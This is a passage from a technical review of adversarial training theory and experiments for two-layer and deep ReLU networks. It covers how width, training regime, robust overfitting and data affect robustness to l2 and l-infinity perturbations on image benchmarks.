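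Their theorem for ReLU starts every hidden weight at zero, uses no biases and gives the positive and negative output weights equal total squared size. Under these conditions, neurons whose output weights have the same sign stay parallel throughout training. At any width the network is equivalent to two neurons, and on this symmetric data it approaches

max(0, u·x) − max(0, −u·x) = u·x,

a linear function. Width therefore has no effect on the number of samples. The proof needs n to be much larger than d² log n, which is about 10 million samples for MNIST and 180 million for CIFAR-10. The required number would be similar for a linear model, so the theorem gives no advantage to the hidden layer.

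Adversarial training can fail completely when the inputs have far more dimensions than there are samples. Xing and colleagues show that the robust training loss then tends to zero, while the robust test loss tends to that of a model that always predicts zero. A linear model trained on n independent d-dimensional inputs of length about √d illustrates why. The weights Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ/d reproduce every training label almost exactly, but their length is only about √(n/d) times the typical label. With 100 dimensions per sample, an l2 attack of radius 1 changes the output by about a tenth of a typical label, and the output on a new input is about the same size.

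Such a model is robust on its training data only because it is insensitive to nearly every direction. Adding an l1 penalty restores convergence to the best robust loss if the true rule depends on few coordinates. Xing and colleagues report the same failure and remedy for weak l-infinity attacks, and that l-infinity training generally needs a lower learning rate and more steps.

### Fitting noisy labels without losing robustness

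In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy training data perfectly and still has nearly the lowest possible test error. Wang, Zhang and Arora (2024) studied this in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. According to *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026), the 2024 paper proved that adversarial training of two-layer networks can reach near-optimal robust test error with both smooth and non-smooth activations, under assumptions on the data distribution.

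A linear example shows how this is possible. Let x = yμ + g, where μ has length 50 and g is standard Gaussian noise in a million dimensions. Take 100 training samples, flip the labels of five, and set w = Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ using the recorded labels. Two ReLU neurons can represent this classifier. Each training sample contributes about 1,000,000 to the score for its own recorded label. For a mislabelled sample, the other samples contribute only about 225,000 in the opposite direction, so the classifier fits all 100 labels, including the five flipped ones.

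On a fresh input, the score is about 225,000 in the correct direction and w has length about 11,000, so the input is at distance about 20 from the decision boundary. The noise changes this distance by only about 1. An l2 attack of radius 10 almost never succeeds on fresh or training inputs. If 5% of fresh labels are also wrong, the robust test error is about 5%, and no classifier can do better.

Hou, Peng and Yang's theorem on noisy interpolation reaches the opposite conclusion because it keeps the dimension fixed as the sample grows, so an attacker can eventually move an input to a noisy training point. In the example, by contrast, a fresh input is about 1,400 away from every training sample. Zhang, Ding and colleagues also cite Hao and Zhang (2024), who found that linear and NTK regression become more vulnerable when they overfit substantial noise.

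The example requires many more dimensions than samples. With 50,000 samples in 3,072 dimensions, this classifier can fit flipped labels only if μ is shorter than about 0.25. The classes then overlap so much that even the best classifier gets 40% of clean inputs wrong.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues extended the theory to a simplified vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches. One patch contains a signal of length M that identifies the class, and the others contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate. If an l2 attacker can move each patch by τ, the robust test error after adversarial training is at most of order

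exp(−c(M − τ)²/σ²), for a constant c.

The proof requires at least on the order of dσ²/M² samples and a dimension that grows at least as fast as the fourth power of the sample size. For 100 samples and a training loss of 0.1, the dimension must be at least about 10¹², ignoring constants and logarithms. The signal patch separates the classes perfectly, so the noise is in the inputs rather than the labels.

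### Conditions that no single bound combines

In ordinary practice, people use PGD to train plain ReLU networks of moderate width against l-infinity perturbations, on classes that no network separates perfectly. None of the results above covers all of these conditions with a bound below 1 at the size of CIFAR-10. The table shows where four of the two-layer results differ from these conditions.

| Result | Activation | Attack | Width | Data |
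|---|---|---|---|---|
| Awasthi and colleagues | ReLU | True worst case, including l-infinity | Any, but the bound grows like √m | Any |
| Zhang, Wang and Arora | Smooth | Within β of the worst case, any norm | At least of order (ηT)² | Any |
| Xing and colleagues | ReLU, zero start | Modified l2 attack | Any | Noisy linear rule |
| Mianjy and Arora | Leaky ReLU | PGD on a different loss, l2 | Any | Linearly separable |

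Even the bounds that allow any network are hard to apply to PGD training, because they start from the true robust training error, which PGD can underestimate. Zhang, Wang and Arora's theorem explicitly includes the attack's shortfall β, but no one has shown that the usual PGD attack keeps β small on a two-layer ReLU network.

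## Measured effects of width, and why robust training accuracy is lost on test data

At the scale of CIFAR-10, the evidence on how width affects PGD training comes from experiments. Most of them use deep convolutional networks, whose width is the number of channels in each layer, so a two-layer ReLU network may behave differently.

### Wider networks fit much better than they generalise

Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered inputs, because a robust decision boundary can be far more complicated. For CIFAR-10, they made a deep convolutional residual network ten times wider. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that this improved both robust accuracy and clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack).

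Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, measured how network size affects the fit to training data. On MNIST, they used l-infinity attacks of radius 0.3 and a convolutional network with one filter in its first layer, two in its second and 32 hidden units after that. This network and versions up to eight times as large had a robust training accuracy of 11.7%, because adversarial training made them predict the same digit for every image. Networks of the same size classified images accurately after ordinary training. At 12 times the original size, robust training accuracy was 99.3%.

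On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255 and a 34-layer residual network, robust training accuracy rose from 64.2% at the base width to 97.4% at five times that width and 99.6% at ten times. Robust test accuracy changed much less when Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture with PGD, measuring 48.0%, 50.9% and 50.1% at these three widths. The gap between training and test accuracy is about 16 points for the narrowest network and almost 50 for the widest, though this comparison is only approximate because the training and test figures come from different runs of different lengths. In their own runs, Li and Li saw the gap narrow gradually at the largest sizes.

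### Correct predictions and stable predictions

A network is robust at an input only if its prediction is correct and no allowed perturbation can change it. Wu and colleagues define perturbation stability as the share of inputs that meet the second condition, whether or not the prediction is correct. A network that always predicts the same class is therefore perfectly stable.

They train with the loss

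clean loss + λ·(worst-case loss − clean loss).

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary adversarial training, and a larger λ puts more weight on stability. The experiments also use TRADES, a variant that replaces the bracket with a measure of how far an attack shifts the predicted probabilities. Its usual setting is λ = 6. The table gives test results on CIFAR-10 under a 20-step PGD attack with ε = 8/255. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

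| Training | Width factor | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Robust share of correct inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, λ = 1 | 1 | 77.3% | 66.5% | 48.0% | 62% |
| PGD, λ = 1 | 5 | 85.8% | 62.2% | 50.9% | 59% |
| PGD, λ = 1 | 10 | 85.6% | 61.6% | 50.1% | 59% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 1 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 63% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 5 | 84.4% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 64% |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 10 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 64% |

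Stability, the share of inputs whose predicted class an attack fails to change, falls with width under both PGD training and TRADES. Because it counts wrong predictions as well as correct ones, its fall does not establish Wu and colleagues' conclusion that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbations. Under TRADES, stable errors fell from about 21.5% of inputs at width factor 1 to 13.8% at width factor 5, a larger drop than the drop in stability. Among inputs that the network classifies correctly, the robust share fell with width under PGD training but not under TRADES. The fall under PGD training does not necessarily show greater vulnerability either, since the extra inputs that a wider network gets right may be difficult ones close to the decision boundary.

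### The square-root bound on steepness

Wu and colleagues argue that wider networks are less stable because their loss changes more steeply with the input. They consider fully connected ReLU networks with H hidden layers of width m, whose trained weights stay within R/√m of their starting values. They prove that, within a small l2 ball around an input, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input has length at most of order √(mH), so quadrupling the width doubles the bound.

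This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that wider networks are steeper. In the two-layer networks that Wang, Mianjy and colleagues analysed, the slope near the starting weights is about √(d/2) at every large width, so a bound of order √m can grow while the slope stays the same. The theorem also covers only very small attacks. For one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons, the attack radius must be below c/330 for some small constant c.

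The measurements are better evidence. During TRADES training on CIFAR-10, Wu and colleagues recorded the largest l1 norm of the loss gradient over ten attack steps, which is the right norm for an l-infinity attack. This maximum was generally larger in wider networks. These were deep networks, and the loss gradient depends on the network's confidence as well as the steepness of its output.

### Stronger regularisation for wider networks

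With λ tuned separately for each width, the best values under TRADES were 9, 12 and 18 for width factors 1, 5 and 10, giving robust accuracies of 48.0%, 55.6% and 56.4%. Going from width factor 5 to 10 thus raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points, whereas with λ fixed at 6 the same change lowered it by 0.3. PGD training gained more from tuning. Raising λ from 1 to 2 increased the widest network's robust accuracy from 50.1% to 55.8%, and a larger value might do better, since 2 was the largest tried. An experimenter who tunes λ on a small network and reuses it on a wide one can therefore mistake weak regularisation for harm caused by width.

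Wu and colleagues found a way to choose λ with less compute. They tune λ once on a thin network and record the ratio of the clean loss to the robustness term at the end of training. When they train a wider network, they raise λ if the ratio falls below that value and lower λ if it rises above it. For the widest network, this gave λ = 16.4 and a robust accuracy of 56.5%. It took 50 GPU-hours, compared with 192 for trying six values by hand.

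### Whether failed attacks make wide networks look robust

Failed attacks could bias comparisons between widths. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*. They trained a fully connected network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network on MNIST, and a residual network on CIFAR-10, each at ten widths. They used ordinary training, so their results concern the effect of width without adversarial training.

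At the same perturbation size, the larger networks made fewer errors under PGD than the smaller ones in all three architectures. Gupta and colleagues found the same trend with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that includes a random search needing no gradients. They also ran a diagnostic tool with six indicators of known gradient-attack failures, and none was triggered. Known attack failures therefore do not explain the larger networks' advantage, although no set of attacks can prove that a network is robust. The tests used 1,000 images, so small differences between neighbouring sizes could be due to chance.

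Gupta and colleagues also estimated a lower bound on each network's l2 Lipschitz constant by sampling points near the test images. The estimate tended to fall as the fully connected and residual networks grew, in line with von Berg and colleagues' finding that stability rises with width under ordinary training. Wu and colleagues measured steeper networks, but they used adversarial training and a different norm, so the results do not conflict. The experiment on the fully connected network is the closest of these to the theory of two-layer networks, and it showed no sign that width is harmful without adversarial training.

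### Width, data and compute in the most robust networks

AutoAttack has become the standard test for comparing robust networks. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) lists its results for public CIFAR-10 networks at l-infinity radius 8/255. The leading networks are all deep, and the highest robust accuracy is 73.7%, from a 94-layer residual network with width factor 16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024. Its clean accuracy is 93.7%.

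A few pairs of results in this list and in Wu and colleagues' own tests differ in only one or two respects:

| Change | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Width factor 10 to 20, 28 layers, extra unlabelled images in both | 60.0% | 61.8% |
| Extra unlabelled images added, width factor 10, 34 layers before and 28 after | 54.7% | 60.0% |
| 28 layers and width factor 10 to 70 layers and width factor 16, generated images in both | 63.4% | 66.1% |
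| 2021 training method to 2023 method with better image generators, same 70-layer architecture | 66.1% | 70.7% |

Additional data raised accuracy by 5.3 points, even though the network trained on it had fewer layers. Doubling the width added 1.8 points. Better generated images probably account for much of the improvement in the last row, but other details of training may have changed too.

Compute increases with both width and data, so its separate effect is hard to measure. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, one TRADES run took 12 GPU-hours at width factor 1, 20 at factor 5 and 32 at factor 10. More images also usually mean more training steps. A fair test of width would give each network the same compute and the same data, which these comparisons do not do.

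### Robust overfitting and early stopping

Rice, Wong and Kolter documented robust overfitting in *Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2020). According to Li and Li, Rice and colleagues found it on several datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out data was highest.

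Lee and Chung measured the decline in ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, over ten runs of PGD training on CIFAR-10, each lasting 200 epochs (passes over the data). Robust test accuracy typically peaked between epochs 100 and 120, soon after they reduced the learning rate tenfold. By the end of training, 10.2% of test images had lost their robustness and 3.3% had gained it, so robust accuracy fell from 44.6% to 37.7%. Under TRADES, the net loss was 3.6 percentage points.

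Without an attack, the final network still correctly classified more than 95% of the images that had lost robustness. Its accuracy on the same images dropped almost to zero as the attack radius approached 8/255. Wu and colleagues likewise found that robust overfitting came mainly from falling stability, not from worse clean predictions.

The decline occurs at a fixed width, so differences in width cannot fully explain it. Fu and Wang's kernel theory also predicts that a very wide network loses robustness if trained for too long, though under an unusual attack. A theory of feature learning must explain why the weights keep changing in a harmful direction after the network has learned to classify clean inputs.

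### Robust memorisation with good clean accuracy

Li and Li argue that adversarial training can combine a general rule for clean inputs with memorised labels for attacked training samples. For example, a function could output the stored labels inside the attack balls around the n training samples and follow an accurate but fragile classifier everywhere else. It would have almost no clean test error and zero robust training error, but it would be as fragile as the original classifier on new inputs.

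For inputs with D coordinates, a ReLU network needs only about nD more parameters than the fragile classifier to approximate this function. For CIFAR-10, that is about 150 million, ignoring logarithmic factors. Low robust error on new inputs can require exponentially many parameters in the worst case, so memorisation may need far fewer. This comparison does not show which function training will find, so Li and Li also follow gradient descent on a simplified dataset.

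Each input has one signal patch and a few patches of Gaussian noise, as in Zhang, Ding and colleagues' transformer model. Each patch has d coordinates. The signal is αyw*, where y is the label, w* is a fixed unit vector and α is the signal's strength. The noise has no component along w*. The network is convolutional with two layers, and it applies the same hidden weights to every patch and adds up the responses.

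The paper's network uses the activation max(0, z)^q, where q is an odd number such as 3, instead of ordinary ReLU. Each neuron has a partner with the opposite weights and the opposite output sign, and each pair contributes ½(w·z)^q for a patch z. The abstract gives the required width as order nD, but the theorem assumes a width of order n, so nD is closer to the number of weights.

The training loss includes both clean and attacked inputs. The attack can change only the strength of the signal, and its radius is just below α, so the surviving signal is about α/√d or slightly less. If d = 10,000, about 1% of the signal survives. With q = 3, a neuron's response to it is a millionth of its response to the full signal.

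Training then passes through three stages:

1. The network learns the signal from the clean inputs. A neuron that already points slightly towards w* has a larger gradient, so the best-aligned neuron grows fastest. This continues until its alignment with w* is of order 1/α, which is enough to classify clean inputs correctly.
2. Signal learning almost stops. The clean loss is now small and provides little gradient. The attacked inputs still have a large loss, but they contain too little of the signal to push the weights much further towards w*.
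3. The network memorises noise. The attack leaves the noise patches unchanged, so the weights can lower the loss on an attacked training sample by aligning with that sample's noise. They eventually do this for every training sample. Because each sample has weight 1/n in the loss, the number of steps this takes is proportional to n.

The final network's clean test error and robust training error are both close to zero, but its robust test error is at least about 50% because the noise in a new input is unrelated to the input's label. The sign of the signal would be a robust classifier, since it remains correct under every allowed attack. The network does not fully use it because nonlinear neurons barely respond to a weakened signal.

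Li and Li simulated the process with 20 samples, d = 100 and ten neurons. They observed the three stages, and the trained network reached 100% robust training accuracy, 98.5% clean test accuracy and 17.5% robust test accuracy. But they set both the attack radius and the signal strength to 10. An attacker can then remove the signal entirely, so no classifier can exceed 50% robust accuracy. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the order of the stages than for the claim that training missed a robust solution.

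The theorem also restricts the training attack to the signal, whereas PGD on real images can change every pixel and might disrupt the noise patterns that the network would otherwise memorise. The theorem does not compare widths, so it does not determine whether a network much narrower than n would avoid memorisation or fail to fit the training data.

### Samples whose robust features the network cannot learn

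In Li and Li's model, the attack nearly erases the signal in every sample, so the network has to memorise all of them. Lee and Chung instead trace robust overfitting to a small subset of the training samples. They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods and ten random seeds. They then took each network at its peak robust test accuracy and attacked the training images with PGD. An image is "robustly unlearnable" for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassify its attacked version.

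| Architecture | Robustly unlearnable images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 18.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10.4% |
| Residual network, 28 layers, width factor 10 | 1,697 | 3.4% |
| Residual network, 34 layers, width factor 10 | 1,559 | 3.1% |

For ResNet-18, the number falls to 38 at an attack radius of 2/255 and rises to 7,865 at 10/255. Lee and Chung conclude that a small architecture cannot represent the robust features of some images. However, all 60 networks had trained on these images, so the counts alone don't show whether a larger network classifies more of them correctly because it learned better features or because it memorised more.

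The theory builds the limitation into the network. Each training sample contains one of two signal directions, u or v. The network has two layers and cubic neurons, and a constraint keeps its hidden weights orthogonal to v, so it can learn u but cannot detect the signal in samples that contain v.

If every training sample contains u, the network learns this direction early. The loss on all samples then becomes small and the gradients shrink, so the weights never align strongly with the noise and robust test error tends to zero.

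Adding a few samples with v raises robust test error to at least about 50%, even though the network still learns u and every test input contains this learnable signal. The loss on the added samples stays large and keeps producing gradients, and the weights can reduce it only by memorising noise. The theorem applies when the number of these samples is between a constant and a small multiple of log d. It also requires a dimension of at least order n² and long training.

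The damage spreads to other inputs because memorised noise gives an attacker a direction to use. Suppose a neuron learns to respond with 1 to a noise patch g. The shortest weight vector that does this is g/‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the patch's l2 length. Its l1 norm is about 0.8/σ, where σ is the noise level. An l-infinity attack of radius ε can therefore shift the neuron's input by about 0.8ε/σ on any new patch. With σ = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, the values in Lee and Chung's simulation, the shift is 1.0. The attacker can produce a response as large as the memorised one in several patches at once.

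In that simulation, with 80 neurons and 200 samples, robust training accuracy reached 100% while robust test accuracy collapsed as the share of unlearnable samples grew. Lee and Chung found a similar pattern when they trained ResNet-18 on subsets of CIFAR-10. As they replaced more of the learnable images with unlearnable ones, up to 20%, robust test accuracy declined more steeply late in training.

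They also trained ResNet-18 after shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images. The network still fitted nearly all of these images under attack, and its robust test accuracy was almost the same throughout training as with correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images reduced robust test accuracy much more. This suggests that ResNet-18 learns little that generalises from the unlearnable images, even when their labels are correct.

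Changing the training targets can prevent most of the decline. In adversarial distillation, a network learns from the probabilities predicted by a robust "teacher" network instead of from fixed labels. Averaged over five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell 7.2 points from its peak when the teacher was confident on the unlearnable images, but 0.5 points when it was uncertain on them. The confident teacher was itself more robust, with 66.1% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 57.7% for the uncertain one. The two teachers differ in other ways, so their confidence on these images may not explain the whole difference.

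### An experiment to separate the explanations

Neither width nor training length alone is likely to cause robust overfitting, because the decline nearly disappeared when distillation used a different teacher. Long training seems to do harm when some samples still have a large loss that the network can reduce only by memorising them. Extra width could help by making more robust features available, or do harm by making memorisation easier. More data could help the network learn general features, but it would also bring in more difficult samples.

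An experiment on two-layer ReLU networks could separate these effects by varying width and sample size independently under l-infinity PGD training. It would tune λ for each width and measure robust training and test error throughout training. It would also identify difficult samples using networks that had not trained on them, since a network can memorise a difficult sample and classify it correctly. It would then train each network separately on three versions of the data: the full set, the set without the difficult samples, and the set with the same number of random samples removed.

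If difficult samples cause the decline, removing them should prevent it at every width, while removing random samples should not. If excess width is the cause, the decline should still get worse with width after the difficult samples are removed, when networks are compared at equal robust training error. If a shortage of data is the cause, the decline should shrink as the training set grows with the share of difficult samples held fixed. All three tests need the same unfiltered test set, because removing difficult training samples could also lower peak accuracy on difficult test inputs.

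## Fixed against learned features on the same task

If two networks face different data or attacks, a difference in their robustness may not come from their features. Comparing a trained two-layer ReLU network with its own NTK, on the same classification task and under the same l-infinity attack, avoids this problem.

### Sparse data and a lower bound for fixed features

*Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) models each input as x = Mz plus noise, where the d columns of M are orthogonal unit vectors. The hidden vector z has only about k nonzero entries, each between 1/√k and 1 in absolute value. The label is the sign of w*·z, where every entry of w* is of order 1.

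They train a network with slightly more than d neurons, first on clean inputs and then on inputs attacked with a single gradient step. On fresh inputs, its robust error tends to zero against every l-infinity attack of radius about 1/k^1.76. By contrast, every function the NTK can represent has a robust error close to 50% at the much smaller radius 1/k^100, whichever algorithm chooses its weights. The same holds for linear classifiers and polynomials of any fixed degree. This lower bound on robust error applies even when M is the identity and there is no noise, where a linear classifier gets every clean input right.

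An example shows what the fixed features lack. Suppose each input has d = 10,000 coordinates, of which 25 are nonzero and equal to 0.2 or −0.2. The label is the sign of their sum, and the attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.002. A linear classifier that sums all the coordinates gives a score between −5 and 5, but the attack can change that score by 10,000 × 0.002 = 20.

A ReLU network can first replace each coordinate with

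max(0, xᵢ − 0.1) − max(0, −xᵢ − 0.1),

which is zero whenever xᵢ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The attack then has no effect on the 9,975 coordinates that started at zero. The other 25 together change the score by at most 25 × 0.002 = 0.05. Since 25 is odd, the clean score is at least 0.1 in size, so the prediction is always correct. This network uses 20,000 neurons, two per coordinate.

Other linear weights v do not solve the problem. Suppose we split the coordinates at random into 400 groups of 25 and form one input from each group. The inputs share no coordinates, so the absolute values of their scores add up to at most 0.2‖v‖₁. The perturbation 0.002·sign(v) raises every score by 0.002‖v‖₁, and at most 100 of the 400 scores can have an absolute value that large. For each of the other 300 inputs z, the attack makes the scores of both z and −z positive. Their labels differ, so one of the two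 predictions is wrong. At least 300 of the 800 predictions for the inputs and their negatives are therefore wrong, so every linear classifier has a robust error of at least 37.5%.

The cubic polynomial Σxᵢ³ withstands the attack because the cube of 0.002 is 8×10⁻⁹. But with a million coordinates, these terms would add up to 0.008, enough to cancel the smallest clean score. Allen-Zhu and Li extend the argument to any fixed degree by choosing a perturbation that makes the polynomial large, then showing that adding most sparse inputs to that perturbation barely changes the polynomial's value. They treat an NTK function as a series of such polynomials.

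The theorem covers NTKs of any width up to d^C, for any fixed C, so the NTK can be far wider than the trained network. However, a larger C requires sparser data, so the theorem does not rule out success at unlimited width. The proof as written also requires k^(10⁷(C+1)) to be at most d, so even for k = 2, d must have more than six million digits.

In this model, a network can learn features without becoming robust. After clean training, the hidden weights have moved far from their starting directions, yet the network fails on nearly every input at an adversarial perturbation radius smaller than 1/k^1.76. Adversarial training then makes it robust by removing small, dense components from the hidden weights. The network must also be wide enough that each of the d directions has a neuron that starts unusually close to it by chance, and about d^1.01 neurons are enough.

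### Labels that depend on a few directions

Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, study a regression task in which only a few directions of the input matter. The average label at x is

g(u₁·x, …, u_q·x),

where the uⱼ are orthogonal unit vectors and q is much smaller than d. The attack has l2 radius ρ, which stays constant as d grows, and the loss is squared error.

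They prove that the best robust predictor needs only the same q directions, provided the rest of the input is independent of these directions and of the label. For any predictor f, let h be its average over the irrelevant part of the input. Suppose an attacker sees only the relevant part and the label, and moves the input only along relevant directions. Under this attack, the average squared error of f equals that of h plus the variance of f over the irrelevant part, so h does at least as well as f. An attacker without these limits could increase the error of f further but not that of h, because h ignores all other directions.

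The best function of those directions can still change. In the linear example with ρ = 1, half the true function has a lower robust risk than the true function.

Sparse data behave differently because they do not satisfy the independence condition. Without noise, their labels also depend on a single direction, Mw*, but a linear score along it is fragile. A robust network uses all d directions separately, because the rest of the input helps identify which coordinates were zero before the attack. Pixels in real images are correlated, so they are unlikely to satisfy the condition either.

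The result also requires an l2 attack. Under an l-infinity attack, the penalty involves the l1 norm of the weights. This penalty shrinks each weight by roughly the same amount, which changes the weight vector's direction. For u = (0.96, 0.28), label noise of variance 1 and ε = 0.1, the best linear weights are about (0.88, 0.20). Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues give a similar example without label noise and claim that the direction changes for small ε. But in that case, u remains optimal until ε√d exceeds about 0.8.

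### Training in two stages

Their algorithm learns the directions first and makes the network robust afterwards:

1. Train the hidden weights without attacks, until enough neurons point close to each relevant direction.
2. Fix the hidden weights, draw the biases at random, and choose output weights of limited size that minimise the robust training loss on new samples.

The second stage must come within τ of the best robust risk. If the competing predictors are polynomials of degree p and the network uses ReLU, a sufficient sample size is of order

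max(1, ρ)^(4·max(p, 2)) / τ²,

ignoring logarithms and assuming that stage one aligns a constant share of the neurons. For ρ up to 1 and τ = 0.1, that is about 100 samples times a constant, whatever the input dimension. For a broader class of smooth functions and a single relevant direction, the corresponding number is about 10¹² if the best robust risk is at most 0.1. The required width does not depend on d either, and is about 1,000 neurons in that case. The theorem assumes that the second stage finds the exact minimum, although no efficient method is known for computing the worst attack.

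The guarantee for stage two assumes the directions are given, but the number of samples needed to find them depends on d. For standard Gaussian inputs and certain polynomials of several directions, one gradient step on a ReLU network finds them with order d² + d/ζ² samples, where ζ is the allowed error in alignment. The d² term is about 9.4 million for d = 3,072. For polynomials of a single direction, order d/ζ² samples are enough, but the algorithm uses chosen polynomial activations instead of ReLU. In both cases, the number of extra samples needed for robustness does not grow with d. Schmidt and colleagues found that this number does grow with d, but the l2 length of their l-infinity attack also increases with dimension.

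Hassani and Javanmard's random features model is a close comparison, because it also has a single relevant direction and trains only the output weights adversarially. In that model, extra width often raised the robust risk. In Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' bound, extra width increases the sample size only logarithmically when the directions are aligned. But they also limit the size of the output weights, and Hassani and Javanmard do not, so the features may not explain the whole difference.

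An experiment by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the features. Every network had 100 ReLU neurons and 100 input dimensions, and the attack radius was 1. Networks whose hidden weights started at the true direction reached a considerably lower robust test risk than networks trained adversarially from random weights. Starting from weights learned without attacks also helped. Neither width nor overfitting to a fixed training set can explain these differences, because all the networks had the same width and each training step used new samples.

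### Sensitivity and test error in three regimes

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, compare regimes without adversarial training. The target is

f*(x) = x·Bx − tr(B),

where B is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues and tr(B) is their sum. Inputs are standard Gaussian, data are unlimited, and the width m grows in proportion to d. Test error E is the mean squared error divided by that of always predicting zero. Sensitivity V is the mean squared l2 length of the network's gradient, divided by the target's. A lower V means a more stable output.

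Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the eigenvalues of B, largest first. If the hidden neurons square their inputs, training all the hidden weights gives

V = (λ₁² + … + λ_m²)/(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) and E = 1 − V,

with V = 1 if m exceeds d. If all the eigenvalues are equal, the NTK model has V = min(m/d, 1) and E = 1 − V. For very many fixed random features, V = α² and E = 1 − α², where α measures how well the distribution of the random weights matches B.

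The trade-off comes partly from how V is defined. For any function of the form x·Ax − tr(A), the mean squared gradient is twice the variance. When the network is the best fit in its class, V is the share of the target's variance that the network has learned. A network that always predicts zero gets the perfect score, V = 0.

With equal eigenvalues, the trained network and the NTK model have the same V and E at every width, although these values change with width. For d = 1,000 and m = 500, V and E are both 0.5 for either model.

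The regimes give different results when the target depends equally on only ten directions. With 500 neurons, the trained network learns the target exactly, so E = 0 and V = 1. The NTK model is also a best fit, so with E of about 0.25 its V should be about 0.75, but the formula that Dohmatob and Bietti print for V with unequal eigenvalues gives about 0.38, which is inconsistent with their test error. Random features with no preferred direction have E = 0.99 however many there are. On this measure, feature learning makes the network less stable because it learns more of the target.

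They also conclude that, in lazy training, a random starting function raises V without changing the test error. This cannot be true in their quadratic setting when m is at least d, because the test error is then zero, so the network equals the target and has the same gradient. Wang and colleagues' theorem is better evidence that the starting function can cause fragility.

### Width in lazy and non-lazy training

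In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) try to explain why width helps robustness in some theories and harms it in others. They measure P, the average first-order change in output when an input moves to a random point in an l2 ball of radius ρ. Such random perturbations usually do much less harm than adversarial ones, and the networks are trained without attacks.

For lazy training of a two-layer network with one output and a standard NTK initialisation, their upper bound on P/ρ is of order

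√(8m)·e^(−m/8) + 1.

The bound rises with width, then falls and levels off. With all constants set to 1, it peaks at four neurons and is within 4% of its limit by 50 neurons. It therefore predicts that width has almost no effect in networks of ordinary size. Unlike Wu and colleagues' bound, it does not grow with √m, but it is still only an upper bound.

In the non-lazy case, the starting weights have standard deviation m^(−c) with c at least 1.5, and m is much larger than n². For a limited time early in training,

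P/ρ ≤ C·[(√(n·log m) + n)/m^(c−1)]·[1/√(n³m) + 1/m^(c−1/2)],

where C is a constant. This bound falls steadily with width, but mostly because the network's output is tiny. For n = 100, m = 100,000 and c = 2, it is about 4×10⁻⁹ if C is 1. The network has no biases, so on inputs of length 1 its output cannot exceed the length of its gradient. At MNIST's dimension the average output is then at most about 10⁻⁷, and the network has hardly begun to fit labels of ±1.

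In the experiments, Zhu and colleagues trained for longer, running 50 epochs on MNIST with widths from 16 to 16,384. Under the lazy initialisation, P rose and then fell with width. With a starting standard deviation of 1/m², P was much lower and fell as the network widened.

They also recorded how far the weights moved relative to their starting size. Under the lazy initialisation, this ratio fell with width. Under the other initialisation, it was much higher, and it rose with width before falling. So even within each initialisation, networks of different widths differed in how far they had moved from their starting features.

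### Whether the regime or the width decides

The strongest evidence that the training regime matters comes from sparse data, where a trained network with slightly more than d neurons is robust and a much wider NTK model is not. The experiment with 100 neurons also shows that features can matter at a fixed width. Width can still matter, because a narrow network may have no neuron for some of the features it needs. Leaving the lazy regime also does not guarantee robustness, because clean training learns fragile features on both sparse data and Frei and colleagues' clusters.

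The regime is also hard to separate from width in ordinary experiments. Networks in standard or NTK parameterisation become lazier as they widen, as *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) notes, so adding neurons alone also reduces feature learning. Li and colleagues also widened their network when they applied l2 PGD training to their synthetic clusters, because they found that adversarial training needed more neurons to perform well. The neurons tended to separate the clusters, and robustness improved but stayed slightly below that from training with cluster labels. The comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the extra neurons.

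A network can also move between the lazy and feature-learning regimes at a fixed width. *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) controls the regime in deep linear networks by changing the relative size of the starting weights in different layers. When the input and output dimensions are equal, the regime with the most feature learning gives the solutions most robust to noise. However, this noise is random rather than adversarial, and the networks have no ReLU.

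### Varying width at a fixed amount of feature learning

None of these works varies width while holding feature learning fixed under l-infinity PGD training. A suitable two-layer network is

f(x) = (1/(γm)) Σᵣ aᵣ max(0, wᵣ·x + bᵣ),

with starting weights of ordinary size and a learning rate proportional to m. This is a version of the μP parameterisation, in which the constant γ sets the strength of feature learning independently of width. A small γ gives nearly lazy training, and a larger γ makes the hidden weights move further.

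The experiment would train networks at every combination of several widths and γ values, using the same samples and attack radius. Starting the neurons in cancelling pairs would remove the random starting function, which otherwise shrinks as the network widens. The learning rate and weight penalty would need separate tuning for each combination. Adversarial training might also disturb the link between γ and feature learning, so the experimenter should measure how much the hidden weights change direction and compare networks with similar changes.

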